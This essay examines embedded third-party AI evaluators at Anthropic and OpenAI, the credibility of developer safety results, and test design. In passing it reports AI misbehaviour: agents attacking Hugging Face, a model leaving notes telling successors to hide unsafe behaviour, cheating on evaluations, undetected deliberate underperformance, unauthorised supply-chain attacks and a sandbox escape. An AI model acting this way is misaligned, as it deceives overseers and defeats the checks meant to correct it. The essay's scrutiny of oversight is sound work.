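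The choice of questions affects the results as much as the choice of evaluator does. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and chooses its searches and experiments. This gives it real freedom, especially to look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. But it can't extend its investigation to another training run if it suspects a problem there. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October.

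Apollo will examine four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert control.
- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These are good questions, and outsiders could never answer the third from a finished model. An evaluator who tests a fixed list of claims may still miss a problem that nobody thought to include.

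SecureBio has a narrower task, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It can challenge the chapter's evidence and reasoning, but the review starts from text that Anthropic wrote. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards.

### What can they see, and for how long?

Six METR employees have office space and company hardware at Anthropic. They can use much the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture for fear of leaks, since the evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after an internal review, when an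 assessment really needs them. That is a reasonable compromise, but Anthropic still decides what METR needs.

Accenture seems to have less access than Anthropic first announced. When Anthropic announced the partnership in September, it said embedded specialists would have access "comparable to an employee's", though the details were still being worked out. By mid-October, it described its partnerships with evaluators other than METR as early efforts with more limited access. Accenture may get more access as the work develops, but for now "embedded" may not mean the same level of access for every evaluator.

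According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI will give Apollo code, datasets, intermediate snapshots of models and results from training runs, including the rewards the models received and any available records of their reasoning. An ordinary pre-release tester would rarely see most of this. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons, to protect its intellectual property or because supplying it isn't technically feasible. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unflattering.

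Those exceptions make sense individually, but outsiders can't easily check how OpenAI applies them. Training details are both trade secrets and some of the best evidence about why a model misbehaves. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that this overlap had led to disputes between developers and evaluators.

Evaluators can do only as much with their access as time allows. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They initially had two days on site, and further invitations brought the total to six. The incident involved about 1,200 agents, and they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the AI agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

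Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a much longer project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. That is 24 person-months, or six for each of the four claims if divided equally. A team with that much time can run its own experiments and return to results that look odd, which the Hugging Face investigators had little chance to do.

Whether six people are enough depends on what they are looking for. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with what it produces. The volume of transcripts supports his view. If all six METR staff at Anthropic spent 40 hours a week only reading transcripts, at ten minutes each, they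 would finish 1,440 a week, while Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000.

But auditors don't have to read every transcript. With a random sample of 1,440, they could estimate the rate of a problem that affected 1% of transcripts to within about half a percentage point. The same sample would probably miss an event that happens once in 47,000 transcripts, the rate of the first incidents Anthropic found in its cybersecurity tests. A small team can therefore measure common problems fairly well, but to find rare ones it has to rely on automated searches, which may miss the same problems the developer does.

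### Can they talk to staff?

Documents usually record what a company decided, but employees who were there may also remember who objected and which test nobody had time to run. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, argued for interviewing employees because they "help you find your blind spots".

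Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. At OpenAI, Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo can suggest names, but if anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

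Suppose five of the 100 people who work on a model know about a serious problem, and an evaluator interviews 20 of the 100. If the evaluator chooses the 20 at random, the chance of reaching at least one person who knows is about 68%. If the company chooses them by giving the evaluator an approved list, it can reduce that chance to zero without anyone lying. It might even do so by accident, by nominating the senior people who usually speak for a project.

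OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. This helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for. It helps less when an employee wants to raise a concern without the company knowing, because the evaluator would have to tell OpenAI that the employee had approached them. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule has a sensible basis, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, but it also gives OpenAI some power over evidence that could embarrass it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, which would tell readers that information is missing but not what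 it is.

### Who controls publication?

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about the test. OpenAI allowed METR to publish the finding that the model often cheated, so companies with the right to block bad news don't always use it. But if OpenAI had refused, the public might never have learned about the finding.

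A right to redact is weaker than a right to approve, because the rest of the report still comes out. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access that treat publication differently:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge publicly |
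| Third (METR) | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

METR's report can criticise Anthropic's practices or describe an incident without the company's consent. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden text. A few days before the October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

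OpenAI's agreement with Apollo has some of the same protections. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot.

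These rights matter because a redaction can remove the evidence for a conclusion but leave the conclusion in the report. Suppose Apollo found that models had tried to evade monitoring during internal use, and OpenAI redacted the number of cases. Apollo could still report that it had found attempts and tell readers that they couldn't judge how common these were. Readers would have to trust Apollo's judgement instead of checking it against the evidence, though that is still better than trusting the developer's.

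### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Many safety researchers think OpenAI did not provide the employee-like access Altman had promised. Few employees need permission to discuss their work with a colleague, or have to do so without the company's messaging system. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, which he thought OpenAI had made voluntarily, but concluded that they fell short of the pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI presented them as support for its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's 12 September statement.

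OpenAI disputes the suggestion that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time.

The lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the gap between OpenAI's terms and its chief executive's promise. The practice is new, and a company might reasonably start with a limited trial, but Anthropic had shown a month earlier that a developer could give one team much broader access. OpenAI has brought in more groups than Anthropic, where METR is the only evaluator with employee-like access.

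The evaluators have since agreed with the critics on the main point. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, said OpenAI took the task to apply only to "one part of one model's training". Transluce said its access wasn't comparable to an employee's. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. If Meinke is right, readers would learn very little about OpenAI's other models, or about the rest of that model's training, even from a favourable report.

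Apollo's complaint is also some evidence that the publication terms work. Apollo criticised its host less than three weeks after the announcement, while an evaluator that feared for its future access might have waited until the pilot ended.

The dispute became more bitter after OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October. They said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI announced its terms in November, he wrote that Altman's pledge had been an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers to speak out, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals exposed the risks of letting AI companies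 regulate themselves.

Korbak's opinion of the terms deserves weight because he knew from working at OpenAI how it dealt with outside investigators. He had also just lost his job, which may have influenced his opinion. The November terms support his complaint about access, but they don't show why OpenAI dismissed him or the other two. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make remaining staff more cautious about speaking to evaluators, particularly when OpenAI knows who is on the list.

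### Is it better to test from inside?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for embedding outside evaluators. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested the last snapshot of a model shortly before its release. Apollo argues that this is too late, for three reasons.

A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. In that time, a model with harmful goals could start unsupervised copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. Testing the finished model wouldn't undo either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation much earlier in development, so a check before release could not have prevented the attack.

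Many risks also depend on how a company handles its models. A snapshot can't show whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs, or how staff respond to alarms. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. This is harder to do across records of its behaviour during training and ordinary internal work.

In its training records, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator with only the released model might see some of the resulting behaviour but could not easily trace its source.

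OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early snapshots of its models since GPT-4. These help with the problem of timing, but evaluators can't learn from them about monitoring or how staff respond to warnings. Apollo also had an interest in making this argument, because it was already taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. Its reasoning still holds, because testing a finished model can't show what happened during its development.

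Embedded evaluators risk coming to depend on the company or adopting its views. They share an office with its staff, use its hardware and may spend months with people whose work they have to criticise. In the forensic experiment, experts' scores tended to favour their side after only about 15 minutes with a lawyer. Four months inside a company could have a larger effect, or a smaller one if evaluators know that outsiders will judge them by how critical they are. Nobody has measured this effect among embedded AI evaluators.

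Apollo's familiarity with OpenAI could both help and hinder its evaluation. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before release, according to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), and the two have since done joint research on training meant to stop models from scheming against their developers. In the new pilot, Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert control. Its experience should help it know where to look, but it may be slow to notice mistakes that it shared with OpenAI in their earlier work. The partnership has also produced unflattering results, including evidence that models can increasingly put a grader's preferences above users' instructions as training goes on.

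Anthropic has separated METR's embedded team from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects, and those colleagues can't see the team's work. The separation protects confidential information and may reduce pressure on the team to protect the other projects. It doesn't prevent sympathy from developing between the six evaluators and the Anthropic staff they meet every day.

Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks to spot dangerous risks early. It accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Krell points out that large banks get teams of examiners, whose members rotate. Rotation makes it harder for examiners to grow too close to a bank, although each newcomer needs time to learn how the bank works.

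A more important difference is that a regulator sends examiners into a bank, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators. Either company could let an agreement lapse after a critical report and invite someone else next time. It would have to explain dropping a well-known evaluator, so METR has more protection than a smaller group would. Even so, an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to word its criticism cautiously.

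### What do the rules require?

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and gives companies a lot of discretion. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's November agreements may well satisfy it even though they fall short of Altman's pledge. A company can have an external evaluator without letting it read internal messages, choose whom to interview or publish without permission.

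The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out, doesn't specify what that means in practice. They argue that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time to test dangerous abilities rigorously. They also argue that there is no common way to describe what evaluators get, and propose one. Without it, Anthropic could call METR's access appropriate and OpenAI could say the same of Transluce's, and a regulator would have no agreed scale for comparing them.

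Governments can also act after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in the week of its November announcement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. No court has fully tested those claims. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents that it would never show an invited evaluator, but usually long after the important decisions have been made.

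Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance that describe more exactly what an audit can establish. They placed the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest level. METR's new role at Anthropic probably goes beyond that level, because the team can look through internal systems itself instead of waiting for the company to select documents. METR still couldn't rule out serious deception. It works on Anthropic's hardware and sees the systems that Anthropic connects it to, so it would have trouble discovering a system that the company had decided to hide.

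OpenAI approves in advance which models, records and people the evaluators can access, so they depend much more on what the company gives them. They can still find faults in that material, and a serious fault would be strong evidence because OpenAI could have steered them away from it. A report of no serious faults would be weaker evidence, since a problem might lie in a training run, document or conversation outside the agreed scope.

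## How much should an unrepeated developer result count?

Outsiders have not repeated most of the results in a system card, so readers have to decide how far to believe them. A simple probability model shows which doubts about a test matter most. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the error rates of a real test for dangerous abilities.

### An illustrative model

Suppose 200 of 1,000 new AI models have some dangerous capability, so the chance that a given model has it is 20% before any testing. The developer's test detects the capability in 80% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. It flags 160 models with the capability and 80 without it, misses 40 that have it, and clears the other 720. If the developer reports "not found", the model is one of the 760 that passed. Forty of those have the capability, so the chance that this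 model has it drops from 20% to about 5%.

| What happened | Dangerous models among those reported "not found" | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| The test works as described | 40 of 760 | 5% |
| Weak elicitation cuts detection to 50% | 100 of 820 | 12% |
| Detection is 80%, but the company reports 30% of positive findings as negative | 88 of 832 | 11% |
| Both problems occur | 130 of 874 | 15% |
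| A second test with independent errors also finds nothing | 8 of 656 | 1% |
| A second test with exactly the same errors also finds nothing | 40 of 760 | 5% |

Weak elicitation and suppressed findings do almost equal damage, although the first is a technical failing and the second a lack of candour. A company can also suppress a finding without lying if its staff sincerely decide that a worrying result came from a faulty or unrealistic test, as Anthropic did when it classed its influence-campaign result as inconclusive. Sometimes they will be right, but if they are wrong often enough, a report of "not found" is much weaker evidence than it seems.

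The value of a second test depends on what it can correct. Suppose the company suppresses 30% of its positive findings, so that a model reported as "not found" has an 11% chance of being dangerous. If an honest outsider re-runs the same test and also finds nothing, the chance falls to 5%. The re-run would have exposed any suppressed finding, but it would still miss the 40 dangerous models that the test can't detect. If the outsider instead uses an equally good test that makes independent errors, and it also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 3%.

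The conclusion also depends on the prior. If the previous model fell just short of a danger threshold, 50% might be a fairer prior for its successor than 20%. The same "not found" result would then leave an 18% chance that the new model is dangerous.

### When a company reports a danger

Now suppose the developer reports that it found the capability. The test flags 240 of the 1,000 models, and 160 of those are dangerous, so the chance that the model is dangerous rises to 67%. If the developer hides 30% of its positive findings, it announces only 168, of which 112 are dangerous. The chance is still 67%, because the developer has hidden true findings and false alarms in the same proportion.

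This is why an admission against interest, a statement that harms whoever makes it, remains strong evidence even when the source isn't fully trusted. It could be stronger evidence than an honest tester's finding if the company checks unwelcome results especially hard before publishing them. If the company dropped 30% of the true findings but 60% of the false alarms, the chance that a published finding is true would rise to 78%.

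OpenAI made an admission of this kind on 7 August 2026, when it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra if the work didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

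OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main evidence. In-house experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the version people use, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release. That took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra found a way to gain more control than its account allowed within 12 hours of starting.

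A 10% false-alarm rate is probably too high for evidence like this. An attack either works or it doesn't, and OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers, who could tell whether they were real. At a 1% rate, a positive finding would raise the chance that the claim is true from 20% to about 95%.

It is less certain that Astra deserves the label "Critical". The definition requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, or new attack strategies that the model carries out from start to finish against hardened targets. OpenAI's account of its expert-led tests covers two targets.

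Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, supports part of the claim. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In one challenge, Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine with the browser's sandbox switched off. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

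Both companies may be right, because they tested Astra on different targets, and OpenAI allowed web searches while Irregular gave it no access to the public internet. One success shows that a model can do a task, whereas a failure shows only that it didn't do it under those conditions. The evidence for a sharp rise in hacking skill is therefore strong, but the evidence that Astra reached OpenAI's threshold is weaker.

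### Could the warning be an advertisement?

Claims of dangerous power can also help a company sell its product. Critics quoted in El Mostrador's *Por qué las grandes compañías de IA quieren que les tengamos miedo* (2026) argue that such claims exaggerate what the technology can do, raise share prices and encourage regulators not to intervene. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of AI at the University of Edinburgh, warns that people come to feel they can turn only to the companies.

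The best-known precedent is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI said in 2019 was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released it anyway, and The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* argues that the only result was more curiosity about the company's work. Sam Altman later conceded that the fears had been unfounded, according to Dnes.bg's *Защо компаниите, разработващи ИИ, искат да се страхувате от тях?*, a Bulgarian version of a BBC article. He has since accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing".

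Astra fits part of this pattern. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, which relays the Financial Times, describes the launch as an attempt to show that OpenAI had regained the lead from Anthropic, with cybersecurity among the model's advertised strengths. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber about two months after the Critical classification. This product, a version of Astra for research into software flaws, uses the skill behind the warning.

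If a company in the model reports 10% of its negative findings as positive, it announces 316 dangers, of which 164 are real. A report of "found" then raises the chance that the danger is real to only 52%, not 67%, while "not found" still leaves it at 5%. A reader who suspects a company of exaggerating therefore has reason to trust its alarming reports less, but not its reassuring ones. The opposite is true of suppression.

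One way to judge a developer's warning is by whether it hurt the developer's business. Mint's *The Frankenstein problem is old hat* applies this test to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company withheld from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking skills. Anthropic gave up revenue by withholding the model. It also disclosed that the model had escaped a test environment, which a company interested only in sales would have had reason to hide. Mint accepts that Anthropic gained valuable publicity and thinks the company was probably sincere as well.

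Outside evidence later supported at least part of Anthropic's warning. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview and described it in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* as a step up from earlier leading models, with a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, restricted access to its most advanced hacking skills and warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Not all of this disruption came from the classification, because OpenAI had paused some training in response to the attack on Hugging Face. But if OpenAI had wanted only publicity, it could have boasted about Astra's test scores without placing the model at a level that requires safeguards even during development.

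Some admissions have much less marketing value. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. The Straits Times points out that admitting a weakness can make the rest of a message more persuasive, so even this admission might have helped OpenAI look honest. But a company that wanted to seem candid could have picked a weakness that did less to undermine its own safety tests.

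Other statements about danger do the developer little harm. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Listing a risk can protect a company against later complaints from investors that it hid the risk, so this is hardly an admission against interest. An Anthropic spokesperson also said the company might hold models back "even when it costs us", as International Business Times UK reported, but that statement becomes evidence only when Anthropic holds one back.

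### Which way the bias runs

A high score in programming or mathematics attracts customers and investors, so advertised capabilities are probably biased upward. Developers can create this bias without inventing results, by leading with the more flattering of two accurate scores. For example, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* contrasts Astra's headline result on ARC-AGI-3 with its much lower score on the neutral harness.

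Developers' results are likely to understate most dangers, because a positive finding can bring bad publicity, delays and extra safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic faced a backlash on social media after disclosing that Claude Opus 4 had, in a test, alerted the authorities that it was being used unethically. todayheadline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* suggests that this could make other companies less open. A developer that searches thoroughly for bad behaviour and publishes what it finds may seem to have a worse model than a rival that barely looked.

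Cybersecurity is an exception because the same skill is both a selling point and a danger. A developer could be biased to overstate or understate it, so how much a particular claim hurts the developer is a better guide than a general rule. Biology is less ambiguous because, although customers want help with medical research, a company gains little from advertising that its model could help design a pathogen.

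Reassuring claims about a model's behaviour deserve the same caution as reassuring claims about its abilities. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one most likely to act as its developers intend. On 28 September, AISI announced that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than previous OpenAI models had. The evaluations were different, so both results could be accurate, but the developer's was more reassuring, as one would expect. OpenAI had already amended its system card on 9 September to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

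### Should readers wait for replication?

Some people would give developers' results very little weight until an outsider replicates them. The measured effects of sponsorship in other fields support this, and so does the damage caused by suppression in the model. This is a sensible default for high scores on advertised skills and for "not found" results.

The rule works poorly for reported dangers, because suppression doesn't weaken those findings and waiting for confirmation could delay precautions that people need immediately. Rejecting a "not found" result only returns the reader to the 20% chance they started with, and doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

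Others would trust developers because they are best at drawing out a model's abilities. METR followed similar reasoning when TIME visited in 2024. To test whether models could copy themselves and survive on their own, its researchers gave them useful tools, the best prompts they could find and extra training on the skills required. If a model still came nowhere near succeeding, METR was relatively confident that it couldn't succeed in the real world. Failure after that much help is better evidence that a model lacks an ability than failure after a few simple prompts.

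Developers can often provide more of this help than outsiders. But their skill in finding dangers is useful to the public only if they report what they find. Suppose a developer detects 95% of dangerous capabilities but suppresses 30% of its positive findings. When it reports "not found", there is still about an 8% chance that the capability is present, the same as when an honest outsider who detects only two-thirds of dangerous capabilities reports "not found". Which of them to trust more therefore depends on how much more skilled the developer is and how often it suppresses findings, and outsiders rarely know either.

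Even the result of a developer's best effort can become outdated. Samadi (2026) points out in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that OpenAI's own framework treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better tools and techniques may later reveal stronger ones.

A more sceptical view is that all current evaluations, including those by outsiders, are too weak to show that a model is safe. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME in 2024 that "the evals are not ready". The methods have improved since then, but outsiders still make mistakes. In one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, an agent interacted with real users of GitHub, the code-sharing site. AISI acknowledged that its design choices and settings had partly made this possible.

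Independent testers can also share a source of error. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI tested tried to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Deliberate underperformance could be worse, because no tester would see the ability a model was hiding. If one dangerous model in ten could hide its ability from every tester, two negative tests with otherwise independent errors would leave a 4% chance that the model is dangerous, rather than 1%.

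The sceptics are right that these tests can't certify safety. If the possible harm is a pandemic, a 5% chance is far too high, and so is 1%. But for a less serious harm, a result that lowers the estimated chance of danger from 20% to 12% may be enough to change a decision. A weak test can also show that a model is dangerous, even if it can't show that the model is safe.

Some sceptics conclude that a company should have to prove its model safe before releasing it. Whether it should depends on who ought to bear the risk while the evidence is poor, and better statistics can't settle that. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough", since the risks fall on everyone.

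Each position fits some results better than others. Readers can take a well-documented report of danger close to face value when publishing it hurts the developer. They can discount reassuring results and favorable scores until outsiders have checked them. Readers should not treat either kind of result as proof of safety.

### What to look for in a single result

Samadi argues that readers should be able to see what a company tested, what it compared the result with, what rule it used to draw a conclusion from the score, which safeguards were active and what remains uncertain. Readers can check these details along with the company's incentives.

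| Feature | More confidence | Less confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The result costs the company something | The result helps it sell or release the model |
| Model version | The company names the version and its safeguards | Refusals may have hidden the model's ability |
| Effort | It describes the tools, time and number of attempts | It gives only a score |
| Comparison | Experts or an earlier model did the same task | There is no baseline, or the conditions differed |
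| Threshold | The company set and explained it before the test | It chose or reinterpreted it afterwards |
| Margin | The score is far from the threshold | A small change in method could reverse the result |
| Outside check | Someone else could expose a false claim | Only the company has the evidence |
| Known faults | It explains how each fault could affect the score | It offers only general warnings |

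A risk label can leave out much of this. Samadi's main example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI rated a medium risk for persuasion. The model crossed the threshold for that rating only marginally, and only in text; it was a low risk in voice.

An admitted fault can help readers, as with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI warned that Astra might have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI then built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and this result deserves more weight than the perfect score.

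The same system card reports that Astra fell short of the thresholds OpenAI uses as signs of Critical ability in biology. It is reassuring that three of the four main tests used unpublished laboratory data, and that OpenAI also ran those three on a helpful-only model. In one, on predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter mammalian cells, Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only model 0.45, well below the threshold of 0.75. The margin was smaller in a test about the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy, where Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

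But OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary and says several were hard to set. It based those partly on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change them. It also retired an older protein test on which Astra had scored 0%, although the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Some interim versions had worked out from a variable's name how many correct answers to expect. When a stronger model scores lower, the test may be measuring something other than ability. Given this, and Astra's ability to underperform undetected when pushed to do so, this "not found" looks closer to the model's 12% case than to its 5% case.

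## What would a more trustworthy evaluation look like?

Many doubts about a developer's result come from how the developer designed the test, and a better design could remove some of them before the first run. The field trials of psychiatry's diagnostic manual are a good source of design rules because critics have had decades to find faults in the trials.

| What went wrong in psychiatry | Rule for an AI test |
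|---|---|
| Clinicians chose which patients to include | Someone other than the developer draws the tasks |
| Colleagues could compare notes before recording a diagnosis | Graders work separately and don't know which model or safeguard they are judging |
| Researchers described similar kappas in different terms | The developer fixes its labels and thresholds before anyone sees the results |
| Some kappas depended on a single patient | Every category has enough cases for a useful interval |
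| The DSM-III field trial didn't test DSM-II on the same patients | The old and new models do the same tasks under the same conditions |
| Organisers trusted clinicians to send in every result | A central log records every run, and the report accounts for all of them |
| Trials with highly trained interviewers and selected patients revealed little about ordinary clinics | The test includes ordinary users and settings |

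To follow the first rule, outside experts could write 400 tasks, and a statistician could draw 100 of them at random after the developer finishes training the model. The developer could point out broken tasks but not choose among the sound ones. The other 300 could be used in later tests.

Blinding graders is difficult because they may recognise a model by its style. Test staff can remove names and formatting and mix transcripts from several models. To check the blinding, they can ask graders at the end to guess which model wrote each transcript. If graders guess no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

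Fixing a threshold in advance means saying what each possible score would show. In an example from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a developer registers 60%, the average score of science undergraduates, as its threshold on a troubleshooting test. A lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, and a higher one would call for more testing. Plans sometimes have to change. After their trial of beginners ended, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. They disclosed the change and made it before they knew who had used AI, so readers have little reason to suspect that they were helping one side.

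An evaluation that tests people needs enough participants as well as enough answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based work, ten people without a scientific background completed the written tests over two months. Ten people can produce many answers, but those answers reveal little about how other people would do.

Testing old and new models together works only if the test is hard enough to separate them. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct choice per question. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that SecureBio later used a harder version in which models had to pick every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

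### Where the comparison with psychiatry breaks down

A developer can easily separate variation in the model from disagreement between graders by running a thousand identical copies of the model on the same task and giving one transcript to ten graders. This is harder with patients, who remember the first interview and may feel better or worse by the second. However, running a model more times doesn't make up for testing it on too few tasks.

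Some AI tests, such as attempts to break into a computer, also have a clear right answer, which psychiatry lacks, so agreement between graders matters less in those tests.

AI testing is also harder because a developer may change a model's training, tools or safeguards within weeks, while a diagnostic manual stays the same for years. A test report therefore needs a rule for when it expires, such as when the developer trains the model further. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such rules in 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems and found none.

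A model may also have seen the test during training, or may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test. Fresh tasks prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, but they don't help if it can recognise tests in general.

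Finally, unlike diagnostic manuals, AI models are attacked by people trying to misuse them. A test for dangerous abilities therefore has to cover determined experts as well as ordinary users, and one study can rarely do both.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model helps novices with hazardous biology. It gives 15 employees the model and 15 others only the internet, asks them all to plan a harmless laboratory project, and has its own biologists score the plans. About 30% of each group succeed, and the developer reports no significant difference.

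The 95% interval for that difference is about −33 to +33 percentage points, so the model could have doubled the success rate. The participants are also a poor sample. McCaslin and colleagues warn that employees of an AI company may have more technical skill than many of the people the test is meant to represent. A written plan also doesn't show whether anyone could carry it out.

In the redesigned study, novices do harmless work in a real laboratory. All three groups have the internet, and one also has the developer's previous model while another has the new model. The internet-only group supplies the "status quo" that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses as the baseline for uplift.

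| Step | Who does it | What they register beforehand | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the danger | The developer proposes a threshold, and a government institute approves it | The measure of success, the threshold and what will follow from each result | How the harmless tasks relate to a real weapon |
| Choose the tasks | Outside biologists write them, and a statistician draws a sample | How the statistician will draw the sample | The tasks, until the trial ends |
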